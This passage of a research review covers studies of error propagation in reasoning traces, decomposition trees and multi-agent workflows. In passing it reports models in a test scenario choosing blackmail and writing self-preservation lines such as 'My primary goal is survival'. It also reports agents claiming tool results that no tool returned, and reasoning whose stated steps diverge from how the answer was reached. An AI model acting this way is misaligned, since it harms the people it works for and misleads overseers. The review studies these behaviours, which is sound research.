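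A direct test would keep the error the same and vary only how much reasoning can follow it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, using four open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They began each model's reasoning with a few sentences that contained an arithmetic error and let the model continue. Accuracy rose in all four models when they added "Wait" each time a model was about to finish, which forced it to reason for longer.

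Less reasoning sometimes led to more recovery, though. On GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B gave the right final answer in 62.8% of cases when it continued from the error, and in 80.5% when Phan and colleagues ended its reasoning immediately after the error. The model still wrote out a full solution as its final answer, so it had another chance to do the calculation, and the error had not yet affected any other steps. Recovery therefore seems to depend less on how much text remains than on whether the model redoes the affected calculation.

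Early interventions were more harmful in the long traces, and room for correction doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that an early cut leaves the model with less correct work to use. By 90% of the way through, the reasoning may already contain the answer.

The results for short solutions are also less certain than they look. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report drops of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points for wrong numbers in steps 2, 3 and 4, but they don't explain why these differ from the main results. By those figures, the position of a wrong number would barely matter. Operator errors still cause larger drops in later steps, rising from 69.67 to 80.80 points. Room for correction is an explanation that fits the main results well, but it needs to be tested on more models.

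The opportunity to correct a wrong subanswer depends on how many recompositions lie between its node and the root, and on what each one can output. A subanswer directly below the root passes through only one recomposition. If that step outputs only a letter, it can't redo any calculation in writing.

### Corrections that the text doesn't mention

The unannounced corrections that Yee and colleagues noticed also occur in reasoning models. In one problem that Phan and colleagues used, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. Phan and colleagues inserted the error 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter model continued from the error and concluded in its reasoning that the owner earns $20. Its final answer then correctly gave the sum as 7 and the earnings as $18, without mentioning the change.

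On GSM8K, the three models trained on outputs from the larger DeepSeek-R1 most often reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but gave the right final answer. This happened in 55% to 78% of cases, while they corrected the error within the reasoning in fewer than 6%. Searching for phrases such as "Wait" would have missed most of the corrections, but comparing the numbers in the reasoning with those in the final answer would have found the one in the duck problem.

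A model could also have produced the right answer by solving the problem again without using its earlier reasoning, or by repeating an answer memorized in training. To test these possibilities, Phan and colleagues hid the question while the model wrote its final answer, made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", and repeated the original test on new problems with different numbers and details. The table shows how often wrong reasoning preceded a right final answer.

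| Model | Original test | Question hidden | Answer refers to the reasoning | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 48.7% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 68.5% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 71.2% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 71.6% |

The results for new problems make it unlikely that the models were mostly remembering answers. Hiding the question lowered recovery in every model, which suggests that some of the original recoveries came from solving the problem again. But most recoveries remained, and the researchers conclude that the models were not simply ignoring their reasoning.

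In the hidden-question test, the reasoning still contains "3 + 4 = 6", so a model can easily reach the right answer by redoing the sum without knowing the question. A stricter test would keep only the statement that the owner uses six eggs. Many subanswers in a decomposition tree also state a result without its working. The date 2007, for example, contains no calculation to check, so the high recovery rates in the table may not apply to it. Those rates are more relevant to trees that pass the working along with each subanswer.

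Phan and colleagues also looked for signs of error detection inside the models. They took a model's average activations while it wrote a right answer after wrong reasoning, and subtracted its average activations from runs without an error. Adding this difference to the activations during new runs raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after an inserted error from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding it also made all four models about two points better at finding mistakes in other solutions. This supports the view that at least some of the recoveries involved detecting an error, but it can't show which ones.

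### Inserted errors may be easier to correct

The same models rarely recovered from their own errors. On unaltered GSM8K problems, R1-8B's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion 17.5% of the time, and its final answer was right in only 11% of those cases. The figures for the other three models were between 5% and 9%. A model's own errors fall mainly on problems it finds difficult, so a high recovery rate after inserted errors is weak evidence that a tree will correct the errors it actually makes.

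A model may also check inserted text more closely because it looks unfamiliar. Von Recum and colleagues describe a model that responded to another model's correct step with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and checked the step before continuing. A model might be less likely to check a step written in its own style.

This effect seems to depend on the subject. In the blackmail scenario, models ignored handwritten sentences more often than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics problems, where 9.2% of handwritten sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a model will treat inserted errors the same way in every kind of tree.

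### When removed content comes back

Macar and colleagues use a score called resilience to measure how persistently a sentence's content returns after they remove it. They resample the reasoning from the position of the chosen sentence and look for the most similar sentence in the new text. If it is similar enough, they resample again from there. They stop when no close match remains or they reach a set limit. The score is the number of rounds the content survived.

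In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models. They usually disappeared after one to four rounds, and their absence barely affected whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, which helps explain why a single replacement understated their importance.

The same procedure works in a decomposition tree. Suppose an experimenter replaces 1996 with 2007, but a later subanswer about the band's history gives 1996 again. The experimenter replaces that date too and reruns the steps that depend on it. If the root answer changes only after the later date is replaced, it depended on the date, which the later subanswer had restored. If the root answer stays the same after every copy of 1996 is replaced, the solver either didn't need the date or could supply it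 without the subanswers. Hiding the band names can help distinguish these explanations.

Measuring an effect only in runs where the removed content never returns can bias the result. A model that avoids blackmail for some other reason is also less likely to write a blackmail plan again, so those runs would contain fewer cases of blackmail even if removing the original sentence had no effect. In a tree, the experimenter can avoid this bias by overwriting every copy and keeping all the runs, including those in which the date kept reappearing.

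## Tests on workflows of several model calls

In a workflow of several model calls, each call handles one subtask and passes its output to later calls. A workflow resembles a decomposition tree more closely than a long reasoning trace does, because an experimenter can replace one call's output and leave the others untouched. Unlike in a simple tree, one call can pass its output to several others.

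In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested such workflows node by node to find out which nodes most need checking. A language model planned a workflow for each task in three collections covering instruction following, mathematics and programming. This produced more than 100 different graphs. The researchers then injected faults into every node, for a total of over 15,000 recorded runs. They used three kinds of fault:

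| Fault | What changes | What it imitates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output replacement | the node's output | wrong reasoning, drifting off the task, broken formatting | 52.69% |
| Prompt replacement | the node's instruction | misreading the task or role | 28.63% |
| Context dropping | some or all of the text from earlier nodes | lost information | 18.68% |

The shares of each failure type come from a published catalog of failures in multi-agent systems. Ro and colleagues left out failures of control flow, such as repeating a step, and failures of verification, then rescaled the remaining shares to add up to 100%. They applied the same mix at every node, although misread instructions may be more common early in a real workflow.

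For each test, they ran the workflow normally, chose a node, injected a fault, and reran everything after it. The vulnerability of node n is the average loss of final accuracy over all the faults:

vulnerability(n) = E_faults[Δ(y, y′)]

Here y is the original final output, y′ is the final output after the fault, and Δ is the difference in accuracy between them.

This score differs from the fatal-error fraction in two ways. First, it counts all runs, including those that were wrong before the fault. Suppose a workflow gets 60 of 100 tasks right, and a fault makes 30 of those 60 wrong without correcting any of the other 40. The vulnerability is 0.30, although half of the right answers became wrong. Second, only output replacement sets the node's output directly. Under the other two faults, the node still produces its own output, which may be correct. A low score can therefore mean that the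 node's output stayed correct despite the fault, or that later nodes reached the right answer despite an error in that output.

### First, last and middle nodes

Final nodes were the most vulnerable, followed by first nodes, and middle nodes mattered least. Ro and colleagues explain that later nodes can often correct an error in the middle of a workflow, but no node follows the final one to correct its errors.

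The result for final nodes is partly true by construction, because a final node's output is the workflow's answer, and replacing it with a wrong one always makes the answer wrong. In a decomposition tree, this would mean replacing the root answer itself, which a substitution test never does. The difference between first and middle nodes is more informative.

Late errors do more harm in short reasoning chains, possibly because fewer steps remain to correct them. That explanation would make errors in first nodes the least harmful. Ro and colleagues suggest that first nodes are an exception because a misread instruction at the start affects everything built on it. Later nodes may then have many chances to correct the error but no correct information to compare it with.

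The first node of a workflow is more like the step that writes a tree's subquestions than like a leaf, which answers one subquestion and usually doesn't affect the other branches. If that step in the band tree produced subquestions about when each band released its first album, both subanswers could be correct and still answer the wrong question. Replacing subanswers one at a time would never reveal this error, so an experimenter should also try replacing the list of subquestions.

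### Many inputs and many outputs

Ro and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between a node's vulnerability and the number of nodes whose outputs it received. They attribute this to such nodes amplifying or passing on errors from earlier nodes. But in their experiment the fault was at the node itself, and the earlier nodes had run normally. A more likely reason is that a node with five inputs summarizes the work of five others, so replacing its output discards all of that work.

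The correlation may also partly reflect the vulnerability of final nodes, because nodes that merge many outputs tend to come late in a workflow, and the final node often merges the most. The researchers report the effects of position and number of inputs separately, so their results don't rule this out.

In a decomposition tree, a node's number of inputs is the number of subanswers it combines. If the pattern holds for these trees, a node that combines six subanswers is a better candidate for testing than one that combines two. The pattern can't be used to choose which nodes to test in a tree where every parent combines the same number.

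A node's vulnerability had little or no correlation with the number of nodes that received its output. An error that reaches several nodes may do no more damage than an error that reaches one, because a later node usually merges the results into a single final answer. The correlation may also hide an effect among the earlier nodes. Final nodes are the most vulnerable but pass their output to no other node, so including them would lower the correlation.

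### What a temperature of zero hides

Ro and colleagues set the temperature to zero because the failure rate varied with the sampling settings. This removes much of the random variation between runs, so the fault is the most likely reason for any change in the final answer. It partly replaces a null replay.

The drawback of a temperature of zero is that each fault produces one outcome instead of a probability. Suppose that at the temperature used in practice, the root answer is wrong in 10% of null replays and in 40% of runs with a certain wrong subanswer, so the effect is 0.3. At a temperature of zero, the model will probably give the right answer in both cases, and the effect will appear to be zero. If the wrong subanswer instead made the root answer wrong 60% of the time, it might appear to do so every time. Averaging over thousands of runs reduces some of these distortions but doesn't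 necessarily cancel them.

Setting the temperature to zero also prevents any recovery that depends on answers varying between calls. For example, some workflows call a model several times and take the most common answer, which helps only if the answers can differ.

It doesn't remove all the noise either, as the failed reruns by Luan and colleagues showed. A fault also changes the wording that later nodes read, so the experimenter still needs a paraphrase as a control.

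The ranking of nodes may be more reliable than the individual scores. Checks placed according to the ranking raised accuracy more than the same number placed at random or at even intervals, which gives the ranking some practical support.

### An error in one agent or in all of them

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared an error that reaches one agent with the same error given to every agent that reads the shared input. The experiments used HotpotQA questions and three Qwen models with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters. The agents worked in six arrangements: a sequence, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with a limited number of feedback rounds, and a mesh.

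Averaged over the six workflows, a factual error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. The same error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. When only one agent sees the error, the others still have the correct information and can outvote or correct it, but if all of them see it, their agreement no longer shows that they are right.

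These drops need to be compared with the original accuracy, which was low in some workflows. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 38% of questions correctly in the mesh, so a 4-point drop there would remove about one in ten of its correct answers. With the error in the shared input, its accuracy fell to 8%. In the feedback loop, it fell only from 34% to 28%. The largest model had the highest original accuracy in every arrangement but still lost 21 to 33 points.

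The drop of 2 to 4 points does not measure the effect of a wrong subanswer, because Yu and colleagues put the error into an agent's input, and the agent could reject it before passing anything on. In a substitution test, the wrong subanswer always reaches the next step.

Decomposition trees can also have errors in shared inputs. If several nodes search the same database, one wrong entry can affect all of them. Testing one node at a time could then make the tree look much safer than it is.

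### Predicting the final effect from local responses

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread without rerunning the whole workflow for each new case. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), measures how each agent responds to changes in its input and combines these responses along the paths through the workflow.

They begin by running the workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error. A language model compares the two runs at every agent and scores the differences in the agent's input and output from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source, and irrelevant content. From many such pairs, they estimate two sets of weights for each agent:

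input difference = A × (differences in everything the agent receives)

output difference = M × (input difference)

A describes how the inserted error and the messages from earlier agents combine in the agent's input. M describes how much of the resulting difference the agent passes on. Both are matrices because there are four kinds of error, and a difference of one kind can lead to a difference of another kind. For example, a factual error in the input may lead to a hallucination in the output.

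Yu and colleagues measure the difference where the error enters, then predict each agent's output in order, using the predicted outputs of earlier agents as inputs. This amounts to multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products.

In an invented example with one kind of error, the first agent receives an input difference of 0.8 and passes on half of it, or 0.4. The final agent also reads other material, so this message changes its input by only 0.2. The final agent passes on half of that, so the predicted difference in the final output is 0.1. If another path contributes 0.15, the total is 0.25.

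The table compares REPA with simpler methods that predict the final difference directly from the first difference. Each cell gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, followed by the average prediction error. A rank correlation of 1 means that the method puts all the test conditions in the right order.

| Method | 14 billion parameters | 9 billion | 122 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
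| One scaling factor | 0.25, 0.29 | 0.04, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.27 |
| Direct regression | 0.58, 0.26 | 0.46, 0.25 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| REPA | 0.84, 0.24 | 0.85, 0.23 | 0.83, 0.22 |

The mean rank correlation was 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for direct regression, but the average prediction error fell by only 0.02 or 0.03. REPA was therefore much better at ordering the conditions than at predicting the size of an effect. Results for ten subject areas show the same difference. The correlation was high for questions about both DNA (0.93) and photosynthesis (0.82), but the average prediction error was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis.

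The comparison with direct regression is also biased toward REPA. For each workflow, direct regression fitted one set of weights to errors from all starting points, while REPA accounted for where each error started. Since an error in the shared input does far more harm than an error in one agent's input, some of REPA's advantage probably comes from this extra information. Fitting a separate regression for each starting point would make the comparison fairer.

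The model that scored the differences also saw a description of the inserted error. It was told not to treat the description as evidence, but it may still have scored differences higher where it expected to find them.

Yu and colleagues state that their scores measure responses to errors and are not probabilities of failure. A final output can change a great deal and remain correct, for instance if it explains the same answer differently. Changing only "Yes" to "No" can make a correct answer wrong. The normal run may also have been wrong already. To turn a REPA score into a fatal-error fraction, an experimenter would have to check how often root answers become wrong at each score level.

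REPA adds up effects across paths, so it also can't capture effects that depend on several errors occurring together. In a vote among three agents, for example, one wrong vote doesn't change the result, but two do.

The same approach can help locate a fault. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, so that it returned only a placeholder, and measured how much each agent's work deteriorated compared with a normal run. They then subtracted the deterioration that an agent's predecessors could explain:

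unexplained decline = decline at the agent − weighted declines at its predecessors

Negative values count as zero. The agent with the largest unexplained decline was the faulty one in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for the agent with the largest decline when nothing was subtracted. The largest decline can easily occur later in the workflow, at an agent that received no useful input.

In a separate test, the researchers disabled one or two agents, then restored the original instructions of the agent that the method selected. Accuracy rose from about 17% to 31%, close to the intact workflow's 32%. This repair is better evidence for the method's choice of agent than agreement with a label would be.

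### Changing one argument of a tool call

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a much smaller change. An agent carried out tasks involving weather, calendars or medical records by calling simulated tools. When the agent made its first call, the software changed one argument to another valid value before running the tool. For example, it replaced London with Manchester in a weather request, or moved a date by 180 days.

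The agent had already written its request, so it couldn't reject the new value. It could only notice that the result was about the wrong city and call the tool again.

Gurram compared each altered run with a normal run of the same task by the same model. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). The increase was 44.7 points in the 376 pairs where the agent in the altered run called at least one tool and made only valid calls. However, whether a pair belongs to this group depends on what happened after the change, so the group may not represent the rest.

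Of the 516 tasks that the agents solved in the normal run, they failed 286 (55.4%) after the change. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In another 48 it left the task incomplete, in 39 it refused to answer, and in 27 it claimed a result that no tool had returned. The rest had invalid calls or incorrect values in the answer.

The 55.4% is an upper estimate of the fatal-error fraction, because the experiment had no null replay to subtract. All runs used a temperature of zero, but two identical sets of runs by GPT-4o-mini still received different marks on about 15% of tasks. The pairs themselves also suggest noise, because 47 of the 569 tasks that failed in the normal run succeeded after the change, and a wrong argument should rarely help. If 10% of the right answers had become wrong in a null replay, the fatal-error fraction would be about 45%.

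Two of the seven models showed almost no effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually nothing to change, and its error rate was about 95% with or without alteration. GPT-4o-mini often wrote invalid calls or none. Without a record of which calls ran, both could have been mistaken for models that resist errors. Among the other five, the error rate rose by 24.6 to 36.0 points.

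The measured effect also depends heavily on the marking method. Gurram wrote a program that checks the tools called, their arguments, any changes made, and the values in the answer. Earlier versions of the study compared answers with stored reference texts, which described the task but didn't give the correct answer. The table shows the increase in error rate for the same runs under three marking methods.

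| Marking method | All 1,085 pairs | 376 pairs with valid calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks calls and values | +22.0 points | +44.7 points |
| Majority of three language models | +2.5 points | +9.6 points |
| Matching words in the reference text | −3.2 points | −9.6 points |

The language models marked about two-thirds of the answers wrong even without a change, which left little room for that share to rise. Word matching could accept an answer about the wrong city because it still shared words with the task description. Gurram withdrew an earlier estimate that about 62% of errors propagate, because the runs used to calculate it were chosen partly by whether their final answers were wrong.

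The size of the effect may not carry over to current agents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their prompts didn't list the arguments that each tool accepts. When the prompt did list them, GPT-4o-mini's baseline accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

### Errors that nobody planted

Studies of unaltered runs can show how often each step goes wrong by itself, which experiments that insert errors can't. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B pick one letter from each name in a list and join the letters. The model split long lists into shorter ones, solved each part, and merged the results. The researchers then checked every step. The table shows the success rates when the prompt contained only examples of other tasks.

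| Names in the list | Splitting | Solving a part | Merging | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 10 | 100% | 93% | 99% | 85% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 70 | 100% | 93% | 85% | 28% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

With 50 names, each kind of step succeeded at least 92% of the time, but the final answer was right only 42% of the time, because a longer list requires more steps. The researchers describe this with a product:

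P(final answer right) = P(split right) × P(merge right) × P(part 1 right) × P(part 2 right) × …

If a part is split further, the same formula gives the probability that it is right. The product assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are independent, so comparing it with the measured accuracy is a rough test of whether errors were fatal. With ten names, the system made four calls per problem, which fits one split, two parts and one merge. The product is 1.00 × 0.99 × 0.93 × 0.93, or about 86%, and the measured accuracy was 85%. With 20 names, the ten calls per problem fit three splits, four parts and three merges. The product is about 63%, but the measured accuracy was 71%. With only 100 problems, that gap may be chance, but it could also mean that some merges corrected errors or that several errors fell in the same problem.

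Nearly every error in this task makes the final answer wrong, because each letter appears in it. The product would be too pessimistic for the band tree, where a date of 1998 doesn't make the root answer wrong.

The success rates in the table show how often a part is wrong, while a substitution test shows how often a wrong part ruins the final answer. The damage a node does depends on both. A step that fails 10% of the time and ruins the final answer in half of those cases ruins 5% of answers, the same share as a step that fails 5% of the time and always ruins the answer when it fails.

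Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also told the model that it could fix mistakes while merging. In a second task, the model had to replace each word in a list with its length and reverse the order. Sometimes a subproblem was missing its list, and the model still got the right final answer by solving the original problem directly during the merging step. This bypasses the tree, so it works only if the original problem is easy enough to solve in one step.

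In some systems, one result feeds several answers. *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave data-analysis agents 58 business questions in three sets, and the agents answered each set in one report. In one set, an agent has to label what the pictures in travel advertisements show. It then uses those labels to answer questions about audiences, popular images and budgets, so one labeling mistake can make several answers wrong. The paper calls this the avalanche effect, a term that also covers cases in which an agent reuses a result for a question it doesn't fit.

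Kłeczek and colleagues examined the records of four systems and attributed 29% of all lost points to questions that failed because the agent had reused another question's result. Including the errors that started these chains raises the share to 42.2%, so those original errors accounted for about 13%. For each point lost to an original error, about two more were lost on questions that reused a result.

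This is compatible with the finding that passing an output to many nodes doesn't make a node more vulnerable, because Ro and colleagues measured one final answer per workflow, while *AvalancheBench* grades every question. An error that reaches five questions can therefore lose points five times. A decomposition tree with one root answer is closer to the workflows Ro and colleagues measured. If people also use the subanswers, the number of nodes that depend on each one matters too.

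The 29% comes from reading records, not from an intervention. Correcting only the picture labels and rerunning the rest of the report would show how many of the lost points the correction recovers.

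## Errors that matter only in combination

Some errors make the root answer wrong only when they occur together, so replacing one subanswer at a time can't reveal them. In the earlier question of whether either band formed before 2005, one wrong date doesn't change the root answer because the other date still supports Yes, so each leaf has a fatal-error fraction of 0. But if both dates are wrongly given as 2005 or later, the root answer becomes No.

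How often this happens depends on whether the errors tend to occur together. Suppose each date is wrong in 10% of runs, and every wrong date is 2005 or later. If the errors are independent, both dates are wrong, and so is the root answer, in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of runs. If the errors all come from a fault in a database that both leaves use, the dates are always wrong together, and the root answer is wrong in 10% of runs. Each leaf has the same error rate and fatal-error fraction in both cases.

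A shared cause has the opposite effect when the root answer requires both dates, as when the question is whether both bands formed before 2005.

| Root question | Wrong root answers if errors are independent | Wrong root answers if errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Did either band form before 2005? | 1% | 10% |
| Did both bands form before 2005? | 19% | 10% |

The answer to the "both" question is wrong if either date is wrong, so independent errors make it wrong in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of runs. A shared cause lowers this to 10% because both dates are then wrong in the same runs.

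### Replacing two subanswers at once

In a joint substitution, the experimenter replaces two subanswers, reruns every step that depends on either, and compares the result with a null replay that keeps both originals. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain:

interaction = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

For the "either" question, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, because the root answer is wrong only if both leaves are wrong. For the "both" question, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because one wrong leaf is enough to make the root answer wrong.

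The choice of wrong answers matters more when replacing several subanswers than when replacing one. For example, two nodes might both look up when The Shins formed. If the experimenter inserts 2007 at one and 2011 at the other, the recomposing model may detect the conflict and discount both dates. A faulty database would give 2007 to both nodes, and the agreement could make the date look more reliable. To imitate errors with a shared cause, it's better to change the database entry and rerun both nodes, much as Yu and colleagues put one error into the input that all their agents read.

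Recorded runs can help show which pairs of nodes to test. If two nodes are each wrong in 10% of 1,000 trees and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in about 10 trees. Finding 60 such trees would suggest a shared cause, or at least that the same questions are hard for both nodes.

### Redundancy in reasoning traces

Backups are common in long reasoning traces. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, altered single steps in correct solutions to mathematics problems by five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler such as "Let me think...", paraphrased it, or replaced its activations with an average from unrelated solutions. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model reached the right answer. The researchers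 attribute this to redundancy, which lets the model recover the answer from other steps.

In one of their example problems, a boy needs another $400 for a bicycle and earns $16 a week. The model divides 400 by 16 to get 25 weeks, then checks the result with a different calculation. Deleting either calculation leaves the other in place.

The finding doesn't show that single errors are harmless, because none of the four changes deliberately inserted a false claim. The experiment also left the later steps in place, including any that had used the step before it was altered, so it measured only direct effects. Nikankin and colleagues report the finding as a negative result and give no percentages.

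Their main experiment removed many steps from the same trace. They first cut each trace to the shortest beginning from which the model could answer, leaving out steps that gave the answer away. Then they tried deleting the remaining steps in turn, keeping a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and might plausibly write the shortened text. When the procedure could find no further step to delete, 18% to 31% of the steps remained on average, depending on the model and the problem set. A step can therefore become essential once its backups are gone.

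Which steps remain depends on the order of deletion. In the "either" tree, deleting the date for either The Shins or Paramore makes the other date essential. The 18% to 31% came from an order based on the model's internal activations. A random order left 22% to 33%. An order chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro after reading the text was worse than random at identifying steps that could be deleted together, and left 31% to 43%.

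### Testing a step with its context altered

Testing a redundant step again with its backups disabled can reveal its influence. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested each step of a reasoning trace twice, once with the preceding steps intact and once with small random changes to their numbers. Each time, they compared the original step with a version whose own numbers they had changed. They stopped the model right after the step, prompted it for the final result, and measured the probability it gave to its original answer.

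The table gives invented probabilities for a redundant step.

| | Original step | Altered step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding steps intact | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Preceding steps altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The first row alone suggests that the step hardly matters. The second shows that it can lead the model to the answer when the preceding steps can't. Zhao and colleagues call the first difference necessity and the second sufficiency, and average their absolute values:

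score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The score here is ½ × (0.01 + 0.60) = 0.305. Because the score uses absolute values, a step that pushes the model away from its answer counts as much as one that supports it.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "true thinking" if it affects the answer and "decorative" if it has almost no effect in either condition. Some decorative steps look useful. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers that came before a correct self-check, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

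A revised version of the paper includes newer models. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. For a 7-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

Steps with low scores could still matter as a group, so Zhao and colleagues also deleted many at once. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when the researchers deleted the highest-scoring ones. So most of the low-scoring steps don't seem to have been backups for one another.

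The test can miss some influences. Because the model has to answer immediately, a step that only prepares for a later calculation may score low, like the decision to convert to decimal in the binary-digits problem. The test also alters all the preceding steps together, so it leaves out cases in which only some of them are wrong. Suppose a root answer is right if subanswer A is right, or if B and C are both right. Altering C has no effect when A and B are both right, because A is enough. It also has no effect when A and B are both wrong, because C can't support the answer without B. C therefore scores 0, even though it determines whether the root answer is right when A is wrong and B is right.

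### Dividing the blame with Shapley values

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, accounts for every combination of errors. An error's Shapley value is how much it adds to the chance of a wrong root answer, averaged over all the orders in which the errors could be inserted.

For the two dates in the "either" question, the calculation has three steps:

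1. Measure the chance of a wrong root answer for every combination of errors. It is 0 with no error, 0 with either error alone, and 1 with both.
2. For each order, record how much each error adds when it enters.
3. Average the additions for each error.

| Order of insertion | Added by the error for The Shins | Added by the error for Paramore |
|---|---|---|
| The Shins, then Paramore | 0 | 1 |
| Paramore, then The Shins | 1 | 0 |
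| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two values add up to 1, the effect of both errors together. In the example with A, B and C, the error in C changes the root answer in only one of the six possible orders, which is A, C, B. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/6, whereas the test with two contexts gave it 0. The values for A and B are 2/3 and 1/6.

Shah applies this to failed agent runs. He keeps some steps as recorded and redraws the others, rather than inserting errors, and measures how often the outcome is bad. He checked the method on an artificial three-step process whose outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for the third. They added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

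That total implies that each responsible step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The chance of a bad outcome is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if both are redrawn, 0.3 if one is kept, and 1 if both are kept. Keeping a step adds 0.21 if it comes first in the order and 0.70 if it comes second, so its exact Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.455.

Redrawing the earlier of the two steps also redraws the later one, which lowers the chance of a bad outcome by 0.91. Redrawing only the later step lowers it by 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total reduction of 0.91. Single-step tests can also understate a step's influence. Shah notes that each step can look irrelevant if the other is redrawn too, since the other will often go right and prevent the failure.

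With many steps there are too many orders to try them all, so Shah samples them at random. He reruns each combination every time it comes up, because reusing an earlier estimate would hide the variation between runs and make the results look too certain. He also completes each sampled order, since stopping early could skip a decisive step near the end.

Shapley values are a limited guide to repair because they don't show how many errors must be corrected to fix the root answer. In the "both" question, the first wrong date adds 1 and the second adds 0, whatever the order, so each error gets 0.5, the same as in the "either" question. Yet a tree with two wrong dates needs two corrections for the "both" question and only one for the "either" question.

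### Searching for the smallest sets of repairs

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, distinguish these cases by searching for minimal repair sets. A minimal repair set is a group of corrections that makes a failed run succeed, but fails to do so if any one is left out. If both dates are wrong, the "either" question has two minimal repair sets, each correcting one date, while the "both" question has a single set correcting both.

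The method first uses a map of which messages depend on which to discard any message that could not have influenced the failed output. It then replays the run with one remaining message corrected at a time. Finally, it tries correcting pairs of messages, leaving out any message whose correction already worked alone. It considers a pair only if the messages come from different agents, neither depends on the other, and both feed into a later step. It doesn't try sets of three or more.

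Li and colleagues tested the method on 120 artificial workflows in which one agent passes work to two others and a fourth combines the results. Each workflow had 6 to 14 messages that could be corrected, some of which were irrelevant. The table shows how often three methods found exactly the right sets in 90 of the workflows, 30 per column.

| Method | One faulty message | Both repairs needed | Either repair enough |
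|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting one message at a time | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Picking the two highest Shapley values | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Searching for minimal repair sets | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Picking the two subanswers with the highest Shapley values always selects two corrections, so it is wrong whenever one is enough. The search for minimal repair sets needed fewer than half as many replays as testing each correction alone and every pair.

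The method is bound to find every set that meets its conditions if the map is complete and the replays are consistent, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. When Li and colleagues hid a random 10% of the links in the map, the share of the 90 workflows for which the method found exactly the right sets fell from 100% to 55.2%. The method returned no answer for the other 30 workflows, in which one faulty message depended on the other.

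Li and colleagues also ran 24 arithmetic tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model in each of the four roles. The method again found every set. Correcting one message at a time missed all the cases that needed two repairs, and so did a model given only the log. The search was easy, however, because each task had only three candidate messages, one of which was irrelevant. In both experiments, they already had a correct version of every faulty message. In a real failure, someone would have to write the corrections first.

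The conditions for pairs suit a decomposition tree fairly well, because subanswers in separate branches always meet at a later recomposition. The map is easy to record, since the program that runs the tree controls which subanswers each call receives. But the method would skip pairs where one subanswer depends on the other, such as those about the basketball player and his wife.

### Correcting a consequence but not its source

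When one error causes others, correcting one of those may not stop the first from causing more. In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in reasoning traces. They identified the errors in each trace and had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each earlier error was to have caused a later one. They linked each error to the nearest earlier one with a rating of at least 4. The links form trees, each starting with a source error that has no link to an earlier one.

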